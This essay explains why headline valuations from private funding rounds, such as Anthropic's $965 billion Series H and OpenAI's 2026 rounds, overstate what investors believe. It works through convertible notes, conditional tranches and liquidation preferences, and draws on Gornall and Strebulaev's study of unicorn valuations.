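# Why private funding round valuations mislead as signals of AI expectations

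## How a funding round produces a valuation

When a private company raises money, the press usually reports the amount invested and a valuation, which most readers take to be what the whole company is worth. In May 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. People who forecast AI progress often treat such a number as a measure of what investors believe. They reason roughly that investors think the company is worth $965 billion and no ordinary software business could earn enough to justify that, so investors must expect AI to become very powerful.

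Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, compares Anthropic's $965 billion valuation with its run-rate revenue at the time (recent revenue scaled up to a full year), which was above $47 billion. The valuation was therefore at most about twenty times a year's sales. The same ratio for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was about 35 in March 2026. Investors pay such multiples only for businesses they expect to grow. But expecting fast growth is a much weaker belief than expecting very powerful AI. Even the weaker belief has to be inferred from the headline valuation with care, because investors paid only $65 billion, for part of the company. The $965 billion figure comes from applying their share price to all of Anthropic's shares.

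### From a share price to a headline

In a priced round, a company sells newly created shares at an agreed price per share. The buyers' money goes to the company. Existing holders keep their shares, which now make up a smaller fraction of the total.

Suppose a company with 90 million shares sells 10 million new ones at $10 each, raising $100 million in cash. It now has 100 million shares, which at $10 each gives a post-money valuation of $1 billion. The pre-money valuation is $900 million, which is the post-money valuation minus the new cash, or equivalently the value of the 90 million old shares at $10 each. The headline valuation, which the company or the press reports for the round, is normally the post-money one.

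In a negotiation, the company and the investor leading the round usually work in the opposite order. They agree on a pre-money valuation, then divide it by the number of existing shares to get the price of a new one. The post-money valuation is the pre-money valuation plus the new money. The new investors' stake is the new money divided by the post-money valuation, which is 10% in the example.

OpenAI's round of early 2026 worked the same way on a much larger scale. In February, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion from Amazon, Nvidia and the Japanese investment group SoftBank at a pre-money valuation of $730 billion, or $840 billion post-money. More investors then joined, and by the end of March the round had reached $122 billion and the post-money valuation $852 billion. The pre-money valuation was still $730 billion, so the $12 billion increase was entirely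 new cash. Anyone who compared February's pre-money figure with March's post-money figure would wrongly conclude that OpenAI's value had risen 17%.

The multiplication uses the fully diluted share count, which covers every issued share plus those that staff options, stock awards and convertible securities (such as loans that turn into shares) would create. If 10 million of the 90 million old shares in the example are unexercised options, $100 million of the $1 billion headline valuation comes from shares that have not been issued. Lynch (2017), writing for Stanford's business school, gives the example of the payments company Square, which sold shares at $15.46 in its last private round. Multiplying that price by all of Square's shares and unissued options gave a valuation of $6 billion.

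Founders and staff mostly hold common stock, while investors in a funding round get preferred stock, which carries rights that common stock lacks. The main one is the liquidation preference. If someone buys the company or it winds up, preferred holders collect a set sum, usually the amount invested, before common holders receive anything. Successive rounds create new classes of preferred stock with their own terms, and Lynch reports that the average American start-up valued above $1 billion had eight classes of stock.

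Forge's *Anthropic stock*, a page on a marketplace for private shares, lists the terms that Anthropic's investors got in May 2026. A holder of preferred shares can either get the original purchase price back before common stockholders are paid, or convert each share into one common share and take part in the gains, but not both. The value of such protections varies greatly between companies. The post-money calculation leaves them out and counts every share, old or new, common or preferred, at the price of the newest preferred share.

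In the example, a buyer paid $100 million for shares in a company valued at $1 billion. The other $900 million is extrapolated from the price of those shares, though nobody in this round bid for the rest and many of them are a different kind of share. Anthropic's headline price came from an even smaller fraction of the company. According to Forge, about 101 million shares sold at $589.01 in May, while dividing the $965 billion valuation by that price gives roughly 1.64 billion fully diluted shares. The price was therefore based on sales of about 6% of the company, and some other shares in the same round sold for far less. The valuation counts the remaining 94% at $589.01 too, including shares that investors had bought for $11.23 in May 2023.

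A headline valuation counts newly issued shares, so it can grow faster than the price of a share. If the example company sold another 20 million shares a year later, still at $10, its headline valuation would rise from $1 billion to $1.2 billion without making existing shareholders any richer. Between Anthropic's February and May rounds, its headline valuation rose from $380 billion to $965 billion, a multiple of 2.5, while its share price rose from $259.14 to $589.01, a multiple of 2.3. The share price is therefore the better measure of how investors' views changed.

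### How a stock market price differs

A listed company's market value is also its share price times its number of shares, and most of those shares do not trade on any given day. Objecting to private valuations because of this calculation alone would mean objecting to public ones too.

Share prices form differently on a stock exchange than in a funding round. The shares that trade on an exchange usually belong to the same class as most of the company's shares, so the price of one applies to the others in that class. Trading also happens every day, so a holder who thinks the price is too high can sell within minutes. Someone who agrees but owns no shares can sell short, which means borrowing shares, selling them, and buying them back later, at a profit if the price has dropped. Both kinds of selling push the price down, so it reflects sceptics' doubts.

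In a funding round, a sceptical investor can do little except decline to invest, which does not affect the price. The company decides which investors to approach. Existing shareholders often need its consent to sell, so trading is much thinner than on an exchange and short selling is hard to arrange, although marketplaces such as Forge's do arrange some trades in private shares.

The price set in a round stands until the next one. The latest round price for an Anthropic share was $259.14 for fifteen weeks, from 12 February to 28 May 2026, and the headline valuation then adjusted all at once to whatever investors had learned in that time. A private valuation can therefore be too low, as well as too high, by the time someone quotes it. Anthropic listed in November 2026 at $1.5 trillion, according to *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026).

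### The headline rounds

Peterson collected five recent rounds from the two companies' announcements. The first five rows below list them, with pre-money figures and percentages calculated from the announced numbers. The last row shows OpenAI's current round as of the start of December 2026.

| Round | New money | Headline (post-money) | Pre-money | New money as share of headline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
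| OpenAI, March 2025 | $40B announced | $300B | $260B | 13% |
| Anthropic, September 2025 | $13B | $183B | $170B | 7% |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | $30B | $380B | $350B | 8% |
| OpenAI, March 2026 | $122B committed | $852B | $730B | 14% |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | $65B | $965B | $900B | 7% |
| OpenAI, autumn 2026 (still open) | about $11B of up to $20B | about $1,261B so far | $1,250B | 1% |

Money that investors have committed is less certain than money a company has raised. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reports that $35 billion of Amazon's $50 billion depends on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone. The $852 billion headline valuation counts that money in full. Anthropic's $65 billion round includes $15 billion that large cloud companies had promised before the round.

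The figures in the last row changed over several weeks. At the end of September, OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a pre-money valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to the Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *OpenAI targets US$30 billion in funding at US$1.4 trillion value* (2026). Three weeks later, the pre-money valuation had fallen to $1.25 trillion, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI拟融资至多300亿美元，投前估值1.25万亿美元* (2026), a Chinese-language account of a CNBC report. On 6 November, Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* that OpenAI had received a first $11 billion and had originally sought a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, put the amount still to come at up to $9 billion.

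Reports differ on how much OpenAI has raised. 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) relayed a higher total from CNBC on 12 November, but Faisal, drawing on the Financial Times, still has about $11 billion in early December. The News International's *OpenAI’s struggles come to the surface* (2026), also drawing on the Financial Times, describes OpenAI as still seeking its $20 billion. Faisal adds that the company has given investors more time to commit. Reuters and Deutscher also leave open whether the $1.25 trillion includes the new money. That hardly matters here, since the two readings differ by less than 2%, but in OpenAI's March round they differed by $122 billion.

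This unfinished round shows that a valuation holds only for a certain quantity of shares, a limit that is normally hard to see in a finished round. OpenAI could not raise $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. At $1.25 trillion, it had found buyers for less than 1% of the company and was having trouble finding buyers for the next 1%. If it had wanted only $11 billion, the round would have closed in early November, the press would have reported a $1.25 trillion company, and outsiders could not have known how little demand was left at that price.

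### From a headline to a belief about AI

Anthropic raising money at a $965 billion valuation shows that investors expect very powerful AI only if four assumptions hold. Any of them could be false, and the resulting error can make the headline valuation too low as well as too high. The example of the company with $10 shares gives a rough sense of the sizes involved, though its numbers are invented.

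1. The price applies to all shares. Say the buyer values the right to get its money back at $2 a share, so that a common share without this right is worth $8. Then 10 million shares at $10 and 90 million at $8 come to $820 million, and the $1 billion headline is $180 million too high. If everyone expects the company to be worth far more than its investors put in, the right is worth little and the gap almost closes.

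2. The buyer wanted only the shares. A chip maker that invests in one of its customers also profits from the chips that the customer goes on to buy. If the buyer in the example expected the deal to bring it $30 million in such profits, it was really paying $70 million for the shares, or $7 each, and at $7 the whole company comes to $700 million. Peterson points out that some investors in these companies also supply them with computing. In OpenAI's current round, according to 凤凰网, investors from the United Arab Emirates were to be joint leaders while OpenAI was negotiating a commercial agreement for more computing capacity from the same country.

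3. The buyer is typical. A round needs only enough buyers to take up the new shares, and these may be the most hopeful few among the many who looked. One financial adviser told the Financial Times, in a remark that Faisal quotes, that OpenAI's round had involved "lots of arm twisting" with existing investors, who have reasons of their own for wanting a high price. It can go the other way: a company with more offers than it needs may turn down a higher bid to get an investor it likes better, and then the headline understates what others would have paid.

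4. The company's value tracks AI capability. This is the assumption that matters most to a forecaster, and it would remain even if the $965 billion were exactly right. A company can build a very productive technology and earn little from it, because, as Peterson argues, the profits may go to firms that control manufacturing capacity or distribution. It can also gain value by taking customers from a rival, with no change in what anyone expects of AI. OpenAI's asking price fell by about a tenth between September and November 2026, and the investors in Faisal's account balked at the valuation and at how much cash the company needs. Those are doubts about OpenAI. An investor could hold both of them and still expect AI to transform the economy.

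## Checking what was sold and at what price

All four assumptions depend on the round being a sum of cash paid for shares at one price. The largest AI rounds of 2026 were more complicated. An announced total can combine cash paid at once, cash promised for a later date, cash owed only if certain conditions are met, and loans made years earlier that now convert into shares. An investor who chose to pay $589 for a share in May presumably thought it was worth at least that much then, but a lender whose old contract entitles it to a share for $21 reveals nothing about what it thinks the share is worth now.

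### Old loans inside a new round

Such a loan is usually a convertible note, which converts into shares at a later funding round. Lenders take their risk before anyone has set a price for that round, so they normally pay less per share than the new investors. The contract may give them a discount, such as 10% off the new price, or a cap on the price they pay per share.

Suppose an investor lent the example company $10 million early on, with the loan converting to shares at no more than $1 each. When the company later sells shares at $10, the lender gets 10 million shares, worth $100 million at the new price. If the company includes the old loan in the total it announces, that total overstates the new cash by $10 million.

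Anthropic's May 2026 round, its Series H, appears to include a large conversion of this kind. Forge divides the round into four classes of preferred share:

| Class | Price per share | Shares | Money | Portion of the new shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H-1 | $589.01 | 70.1M | $41.29B | 27% |
| H-2 | $589.01 | 30.9M | $18.20B | 12% |
| H-4 | $50.48 | 70.7M | $3.57B | 27% |
| H-3 | $20.93 | 92.8M | $1.94B | 35% |
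| All four | $245.82 on average | 264.4M | $65.00B | 100% |

The amounts add up to the $65 billion Anthropic announced. The shares at $50.48 and $20.93 account for 8.5% of that money but about 62% of the new shares. They pull the average price down to $246, below the $259.14 investors paid in February. Someone who knew only the total raised and the number of new shares would conclude that Anthropic's price had fallen that spring, when it had more than doubled.

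The low prices look like the product of old contracts. Forge lists shares at exactly $20.93 in Anthropic's rounds of March 2025, September 2025, February 2026 and May 2026, while the price for new investors rose from $56.09 to $589.01. Separate negotiations are unlikely to have produced the same price four times, but a cap written into a convertible note years earlier would. The other low price, $50.48, is 10% below the March 2025 price of $56.09, which matches a typical note discount. These cheaper classes made up 60% of the new shares in March 2025 but 12% in February 2026, so the same correction can't be applied to every round.

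Amazon's accounts suggest that Amazon held the notes. In its report for the first quarter, Amazon (2026) disclosed that it had put $8 billion into Anthropic's convertible notes between 2023 and 2025, and that some of them had since become preferred stock. It valued the remaining notes at $42.2 billion on 31 March 2026. At February's price of $259.14 a share, that equals about 163 million shares, close to the 163.4 million in the two cheap classes. The original cost matches less closely. Subtracting Amazon's unrealised gain of $36.3 billion leaves about $5.9 billion, against $5.5 billion for the two classes in Forge's data. Amazon also allows for the difficulty of selling such notes when it values them, so the close match in share numbers may be partly luck. Amazon's notes are still the simplest explanation of the cheap shares.

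Notes like these also explain most of the loss in the draft prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing. According to AsiaOne's *Anthropic logged net loss of over $102b in first half of 2026* (2026), a Reuters report with its headline figure in Singapore dollars, the company lost US$80.7 billion in six months, largely because its convertible bonds had risen in value. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) puts that part of the loss at $72 billion. It involved no cash leaving the company. Anthropic owed its noteholders shares at a fixed price, so the debt grew as the shares became more valuable, and accountants record that increase as a loss. The example company would likewise have booked a $90 million loss on its $10 million note as its share price rose from $1 to $10.

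By a rough calculation, the 163.4 million cheap shares could account for most of the charge. At $589.01 each, they are worth $96 billion. Their value rose by $54 billion in one quarter if we start from the $42.2 billion at which Amazon carried its notes in March, or by $73 billion over the half-year if we start from $140.97 a share, the price of Anthropic's last round before 2026. The second result is very close to $72 billion, but it may make the theory look stronger than it is, because Amazon was already valuing its notes well above $140.97 a share at the end of 2025.

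Most of the $80.7 billion loss came from the rise in Anthropic's valuation, so the figure doesn't show how much cash the company spent. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the prospectus, reports a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion for the same six months.

Mowshowitz also calls the notes "de facto converted" by October. They had probably not formally converted by the end of June. When Amazon converted some notes earlier in the year, it moved the gain into its reported income. Converting the rest at May's price would have added about $90 billion, but Amazon's *Net sales increased 20% year-over-year* (2026) reports only $53.4 billion of non-operating income for the second quarter.

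According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, Amazon's filing attributes $50.5 billion, almost all of that income, to its Anthropic preferred stock. The cheap shares that Forge lists as outstanding may therefore have been ones that Anthropic had only set aside for the notes.

The price of $589.01 is still valid, because investors did pay it for 101 million shares. It would be a mistake to use the $246 average instead, because that average includes low prices from when Anthropic was a far smaller company. Multiplied by Anthropic's 1.64 billion fully diluted shares, the average gives a valuation of $403 billion. The notes do change two other figures. Anthropic had received about $5.5 billion of the $65 billion before the round. The pre-money valuation of $900 billion overstates what the other existing holders owned, because about $91 billion of it is the gain on the notes. The remaining $809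 billion covers everyone else's shares, options and stock awards.

The round also included $15 billion that cloud companies had already promised. Anthropic (2026) attributes $5 billion of it to Amazon in its announcement of the round. This money apparently bought shares at the full price, since Forge lists no class priced between $50.48 and $589.01. But an investor that fixes the amount in advance and accepts whatever price the round sets contributes money but little judgment about the price. If the notes and the earlier commitments do not overlap, investors newly agreed to invest about $44.5 billion at $589.01 per share, roughly two thirds of the announced total.

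### Two prices in one negotiation

A start-up can also sell identical shares at two prices in the same round and publicise the higher one. Suppose the example company, with 90 million existing shares, sells 8 million new ones to a lead investor at $5 and another 2 million at $10. It has raised $60 million for 10 million shares, a blended price of $6. It can call itself a billion-dollar company by valuing all 100 million shares at $10, but at the blended price it is worth $600 million.

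Here the average is the better figure, especially if the lead investor bought at both prices. That investor agreed to pay $10 for a few shares only because it was getting many more at $5, so its real price was $6 a share. If other investors bought the $10 shares, they may have thought them worth $10, but the lead investor put in twice as much money as they did at $5 a share.

Share-class data alone cannot distinguish this arrangement from a note conversion, since both appear as a cheap class beside an expensive one, but the date the low price was set can. Investors who agree to $5 and $10 in the same week are valuing the company at the same time, so averaging the two prices is right for the start-up. Averaging is wrong for Anthropic's Series H because the $20.93 price dates from March 2025 or earlier.

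### Promised money

OpenAI's round of early 2026 raises the question of when investors pay. Of the $122 billion, Amazon committed $50 billion and SoftBank and Nvidia $30 billion each. Amazon and SoftBank split their investments into tranches, parts that an investor pays at different dates or on different conditions. Their filings and announcements give this timetable:

| Payment in 2026 | Investor | Amount | What it depended on |
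|---|---|---|---|
| By 31 March | Amazon | $15B | Closing conditions |
| 1 April | SoftBank | $10B | Closing conditions |
| April to June | Amazon | $13.7B | Amazon's choice, or a milestone or listing |
| 1 July | SoftBank | $10B | The agreed date |
| July | Amazon | $21.3B | Amazon's choice, or a milestone or listing |
| 1 October (planned) | SoftBank | $10B | The agreed date |

When the round closed at the end of March, Amazon and SoftBank had paid, or were about to pay, $25 billion of the $80 billion counted for them in the total. GeekWire's report on the deal gives no payment dates for Nvidia's $30 billion.

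SoftBank Group's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026) sets out three equal payments for preferred shares, all at a pre-money valuation of $730 billion, with the later payments due sooner if OpenAI listed its shares. SoftBank Group's *Execution of Follow-on Investment (First Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026) and *Execution of Follow-on Investment (Second Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026) report that SoftBank borrowed the money for the April and July payments.

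When the price is fixed in advance, later payments don't reflect a new judgment of what the company is worth. By the time SoftBank's $10 billion October payment fell due, OpenAI was seeking money from other investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, but SoftBank was still buying shares at the February price. A forecaster who took the payment as new evidence for either valuation would be wrong.

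The terms of Amazon's last $35 billion, which depended on a public listing or a technological milestone, are less clear. Several outlets linked the milestone to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026), for example, makes this link, citing the Financial Times.

Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), filed on the day of the deal, gives the terms for the remaining shares. Amazon could buy any or all of them at any time. It had to buy whatever was left once OpenAI either met "specified milestones" or listed its shares in the United States, subject to further conditions. Amazon has not confirmed what the milestones are. Any remaining obligation would end on 31 December 2028. In their joint announcement, OpenAI and Amazon had described the same money as coming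 "in the coming months when certain conditions are met".

The filing does not mention AGI, and GeekWire found that the companies had blacked out the milestone's definition in the attached contract. Amazon would have had five business days to pay after a milestone was met. The commitment would also have lapsed if the companies' separate agreement to develop products together had ended.

The AGI condition remains a press report that the public documents neither support nor exclude. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached," which GeekWire treats as a sign that AGI was not the milestone. But Altman was talking about deals that end when AGI arrives, not deals in which AGI triggers a payment, so his remark does not settle whether AGI was the milestone.

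Amazon eventually paid although OpenAI had not gone public. PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI* reports that Amazon had paid the full sum by 31 July but gives no reason. 张, in *500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic*, relays a fuller explanation from the Financial Times. It says OpenAI had met neither condition, and Amazon agreed to pay after OpenAI renegotiated its cloud contract with Microsoft in April, which allowed Amazon to supply OpenAI. By that account, the payment does not show that OpenAI had reached a technical milestone.

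### What a condition does to the price

Leaving out Amazon's conditional $35 billion would have lowered OpenAI's headline valuation by 4%, from $852 billion to $817 billion, without changing the price per share. But conditions can distort the share price when they let an investor wait for good news before paying.

Suppose an investor agrees to buy 10 million shares in the example company at $10 each. It pays for 4 million now and for the other 6 million only if the company wins a large contract. The investor thinks the company has a 50% chance of winning, and that a share will be worth $14 if it wins and nothing if it loses, so it values a share at $7 today. It overpays by $12 million on the first 4 million shares. But it also has a 50% chance of gaining $24 million by buying the other 6 million shares for $4 less than they are worth, which is an expected gain of $12 million. The investor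 therefore expects to break even, and the press reports a $1 billion valuation even though the only buyer values the company at $700 million.

Amazon's right to buy at February's price at any time had some of this value. In the autumn OpenAI was seeking money at a pre-money valuation of $1.25 trillion. If it had issued few other shares since March, the stock that Amazon bought for $35 billion would have been worth about $51 billion at that valuation. But a listing would have forced Amazon to buy even if it thought the price too high, so its choice was not completely free. More importantly, SoftBank bought $30 billion of shares at the same $730 billion pre-money valuation without any right to wait. Amazon's flexibility is therefore unlikely to have inflated the price by much.

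OpenAI's previous large round was also partly conditional. The Information reported that $22.5 billion of SoftBank's $30 billion share depended on OpenAI completing a corporate restructuring. According to TechInformed, SoftBank paid $7.5 billion in April 2025 and the rest on 26 December, after OpenAI had restructured. For almost nine months, three quarters of SoftBank's money was promised but unpaid. The conditional money arrived in both of OpenAI's rounds, but two cases involving one company are weak evidence that such promises can be counted as cash.

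### Questions for any announcement

A reader can separate the parts of an announced total by asking five questions. When an investor is a listed company, its quarterly reports are often a better source than the announcement for the first three.

- **How much cash has the company received?** Amazon has committed up to $33 billion to Anthropic, according to 张, but had paid only $18 billion by the end of July. That is the $8 billion of notes plus $10 billion of preferred stock that Amazon bought in the second quarter, a purchase reported in Newsquawk's *Amazon (AMZN) invested USD 10bln in Anthropic non-voting preferred stock* (2026).
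- **When will the rest arrive?** A payment on a fixed date at a fixed price reflects what the investor thought when it signed.
- **On what condition?** Most of Amazon's other money for Anthropic is a facility of up to $20 billion, from which Anthropic could draw nothing at first. Amazon releases money as it delivers computing capacity to Anthropic, so the condition depends largely on Amazon's own work. Before a listing, Anthropic would have paid for each draw with new convertible notes, which could make a later round as hard to read as Series H.
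- **At which price?** If there are several, the dates on which investors agreed to them decide whether to average them or to use the newest.
- **Over which share count?** In Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed shortly before its listing, the company expected to sell shares at $70 to $78, against $589.01 in May. The company's value had not collapsed. It was offering 825 million shares, half as many as its entire fully diluted count in May, so it must have split each old share into many new ones.

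## Pricing the protections on preferred shares

The investors who paid $589.01 for an Anthropic share in May 2026 bought preferred stock, so part of the price was for the right to get their money back before common holders. Working out how much they valued Anthropic itself requires subtracting the value of that right, which depends on when it pays out.

### What each kind of share pays

Let I be the sum invested, f the fraction of the company it buys, and X the amount that shareholders eventually divide among themselves. X is the price the buyer pays for all the shares in a takeover, or the company's market value at a stock market listing. In the example company, I is $100 million and f is 10%, so the headline valuation, I divided by f, is $1 billion.

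An investor with plain shares collects fX. If another company buys this one for $500 million, the investor gets $50 million, half of what it invested.

An investor with non-participating preferred stock, the kind Anthropic sold, chooses the larger of fX, from converting, and min(I, X), the liquidation preference capped at the amount available to divide. In the $500 million takeover, it takes its $100 million back. The two choices pay the same when X equals the headline valuation, because fX then equals I. The preference therefore helps the newest investor in any sale below the headline valuation and adds nothing in a sale above it.

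A holder of participating preferred stock collects both the preference and its fraction of whatever is left, which comes to min(I, X) + f × max(X − I, 0). In the $500 million takeover, that is $100 million plus 10% of $400 million, or $140 million. The investor makes a 40% profit even though the company sold for half its headline value.

Now suppose the investor thinks the company will end up worth either $2 billion or $60 million. It ranks ahead of all other shareholders and expects to break even on average, ignoring discounting (the adjustment for having to wait for the money). If p is the chance of success, an investor with plain shares breaks even when 200p + 6(1 − p) = 100, in millions of dollars, so p is 48%. Protected shares pay more in one or both outcomes, so they break even at lower odds:

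| Kind of share | Investor gets at $2B | Investor gets at $60M | Implied chance of success | Expected value of the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | $200M | $6M | 48% | $1,000M |
| Non-participating, 1x, senior | $200M | $60M | 29% | $614M |
| Participating, 1x, senior | $290M | $60M | 17% | $397M |

The press would report a $1 billion valuation in all three cases. But with participating shares, an investor could think the company had a five-in-six chance of failing and still pay the full price.

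These figures depend on the new investor being paid first. Suppose instead that earlier investors put in $50 million and their preferences rank equally with the new investor's. In the $60 million outcome, claims total $150 million, so the new investor gets two thirds of the proceeds, or $40 million. The implied chance of success rises to 38% and the company's expected value to $788 million. The preference is worth less in a collapse when other investors hold larger claims of equal rank. If the earlier investors had put in $300 million, the new one would recover only $15 million, and the expected value would be $951 million.

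Some investors negotiate a preference of more than their money back. A 2x preference pays min(2I, X), which can raise the investor's payout at sale prices between the two outcomes in the example. If a buyer paid $1.5 billion, the investor would take $200 million instead of $150 million, even though the company had sold for 50% more than its headline valuation. The payouts at the two original outcomes don't change, because the investor already takes everything at $60 million and its 10% is already worth $200 million at $2 billion.

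Participation terms often cap what the investor can collect without converting. A cap of 2.5 times the investment would reduce the $290 million in the table to $250 million. The implied chance of success would then be 21%, and the expected value would be $468 million.

All these rights apply when someone buys the company or it winds up. If the company instead goes public in a large enough listing, most start-ups' contracts force preferred shares to convert into common stock, which ends the preference. Some investors therefore negotiate an IPO ratchet, which gives them extra shares if the company lists below an agreed price. If the ratchet guarantees R times the investment I, the holder gets the larger of fX and min(R × I, X).

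Suppose the example company, with 100 million shares, lists at a value of $500 million. The investor's 10 million shares are worth $50 million. Under a 1x ratchet, the company has to issue the investor another 12.5 million shares, bringing its stake to $100 million, or 20% of the company. Everyone else's shares are then worth $4.44 each instead of $5. Other investors negotiate the right to veto conversion if the listing price is too low.

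Strebulaev and Vasconcelos (2022) point out that the newest investors often get better terms than earlier ones. The headline valuation may therefore apply the price of a company's best-protected share to all the others.

### Protections at 135 start-ups

Gornall and Strebulaev (2020), in *Squaring venture capital valuations with reality*, measured how much these rights inflate real headlines. They studied 135 American "unicorns", private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion, and took each company's terms from its legal filings. Their method is a finer version of the calculation above, with a continuous range of outcomes in place of two. Gornall and Strebulaev (2017), the working paper of the same title, sets out the steps:

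1. Guess what the whole company is worth today.
2. Spread out its possible futures from that starting point. The value moves at random in the way that option traders assume for share prices, with a volatility of 90% a year, and the company finds a buyer or lists after four years on average.
3. For each possible final value, work out what every class of share would collect and which classes would choose to convert. Weight takeovers and listings by how common each has been for companies of that size.
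4. Average the newest investors' payoffs, discount them, and compare the result with what the investors paid. If it is too low, raise the guess and start again.

They solve I = E[e^(−rT) × payoff(X_T)] for today's value of X, which they call the company's fair value. Here E is an average over possible futures, T is the time until the company sells or lists, and r is a risk-free interest rate of 2.5%.

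Gornall and Strebulaev assume that the newest investors paid the right price for their own shares. When they call a company overvalued, they mean that its headline valuation exceeds the value implied by that price, so the investors may not have overpaid. The probabilities in the calculation are also not the investors' actual estimates. As is standard in option pricing, they assume that the company's value grows on average only at the risk-free rate. With 90% volatility, the median company in the model loses 85% of its value within five years. The method gives a better price for the company, but a forecaster still has to work out what that price implies about the future.

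In the published results, headline valuations were on average 48% above fair value, and 14 of the 135 companies had headline valuations more than 100% above it. The price of the newest preferred share exceeded the value of a common share by 56% on average. At fair value, 65 of the companies fell below the $1 billion threshold for a unicorn.

The working paper also shows the effect of each right in a standard example, where a company sells 10% of itself for $100 million and earlier investors with equal rank have put in $50 million. The table gives the effect of adding one right at a time and the number of the 135 companies that gave that right to their newest investors. The frequencies for seniority, vetoes and ratchets come from the published version, and all other figures come from the working paper.

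| Right of the newest investors | Companies granting it | Headline above fair value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 1x preference, equal rank | Nearly all | 30% |
| Seniority over all other investors | 30% | 36% |
| Veto over conversion in a listing below half the round price | 24% | 48% |
| Participation without a cap | 13% | 53% |
| IPO ratchet guaranteeing the money back | 15% | 56% |
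| Preference above 1x | 6% | 42% at 1.25x, 94% at 2x |

A further 7% of companies promised dividends that build up if the company doesn't pay them.

Part of the 30% excess in the top row comes from options that the company has set aside for future staff but not yet granted, rather than from protections. These options make up 5% of the shares in the example. The headline valuation includes them at full price, while Gornall and Strebulaev value them at nothing. Without them, the excess falls to 23%. For the messaging company Snap, assumed options of this kind explain the entire excess, because its newest preferred shares carried no liquidation preference and were worth the same as common stock. Snap's headline valuation was $20 billion, 5% above its fair value of $19 billion.

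### Square's ratchet

Gornall and Strebulaev's main example is Square, the payments company, which raised $150 million in October 2014 by selling 9.7 million shares at $15.46 each. The buyers ranked ahead of every other shareholder. Square promised them at least $15.46 a share in a takeover or liquidation, and at least $18.56, or 20% more, if it went public. In their working paper, Gornall and Strebulaev estimate that if shares with those promises were worth $15.46, a common share was worth $5.62 and the whole company $2.2 billion, compared with the headline valuation of $6 billion.

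Square went public in November 2015 at $9 a share. To keep its promise to the 2014 investors, it gave them $93 million of extra shares, which covered the $9.56 shortfall on each of their 9.7 million preferred shares. Each preferred share converted into slightly more than two common shares.

The listing valued Square at $2.66 billion before new money, but that total isn't directly comparable with the $2.2 billion estimate because the two count different numbers of shares. Dividing $2.66 billion by $9 gives about 296 million shares, while the headline valuation is based on 388 million, probably because the listing figure leaves out options. At $9 each, those 388 million shares would be worth $3.5 billion, which is 42% below the headline but well above the estimate for a year earlier.

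Kuhn, writing about how to value stock options in start-ups, argues that a year the headlines treated as a disaster for Square was a good one for its staff, because the common stock rose from about $5.50 to $9 between the round and the listing. He also calculates that Square could have avoided paying out on the ratchet only by growing about four times as fast as it had before, or by listing three years later. If he is right, the investors in 2014 could expect a payout, and the ratchet was more like a bonus than insurance.

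*Revisiting the Square IPO*, by a writer who was at Square for much of its history, calls the company the wrong example to use and questions whether it showed private exuberance. Square alone can't show whether the method works, because its prospects could have changed a great deal in the thirteen months between the round and the listing.

A larger test uses the 44 companies in the sample that had gone public, been acquired or closed by August 2017. Headline valuations had averaged 79% above fair value in the fifth of these companies with the worst returns, compared with 43% in the fifth with the best. The pattern is only suggestive with so few companies, and in a simple regression the overvaluation explained about 10% of the variation in which companies did badly.

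The likely reason is that struggling companies have to offer better terms. In August 2008, during the financial crisis and after several failed launches, SpaceX sold shares at $3.88, up from $3.00 the year before. Its headline valuation rose by 36%. But it had promised the new investors that in a sale they would get twice their money back before anyone else was paid. The working paper estimates that the company's fair value had fallen by 67% and that the headline valuation was four times too high. A forecaster who tracked only headline valuations would have thought investors had become more optimistic about SpaceX.

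### Doubts about the 48%

The size of the correction depends on debatable assumptions. The working paper varies many of them one at a time to see how they affect the median excess, which was 37% in that version. The median hardly changes when the assumed volatility is anywhere between 50% and 110%. It falls to 30% if unissued options are left out, and to 25% if the companies have moderate debts, which rank ahead of all shareholders.

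For AI laboratories, the most important assumption is how investors exit. In the median company in the sample, the newest investors would recover all their money if a buyer paid half the headline valuation, but would lose 45% if the company went public at that valuation. When Gornall and Strebulaev assume that companies always choose the exit that is better for common holders, which nearly always means going public, the median excess falls to 23%. For a quarter of the companies, it is 6% or less. Unissued options alone would account for about 5%, so the protections added almost nothing to those companies' headline valuations.

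The median excess depends on how a company that has done badly would end, so it is not enough to assume that only successful companies list. If every company worth more than $1 billion lists and every other one finds a buyer, the median excess rises to 48%, because more of the bad outcomes are then sales in which the preference pays.

The 2020 article also assumes that later funding rounds don't shift value between existing shareholders. In practice, a company that offers seniority to one investor may offer it to the next one too. Suppose the example company later raises another $50 million from a new investor who ranks ahead of the senior investor in the first table. In the $60 million outcome, the new investor takes $50 million and leaves $10 million. Ignoring dilution from the new shares, the earlier investor now needs a 47% chance of success to break even instead of 29%. The company's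 implied value rises from $614 million to $979 million, close to the headline valuation.

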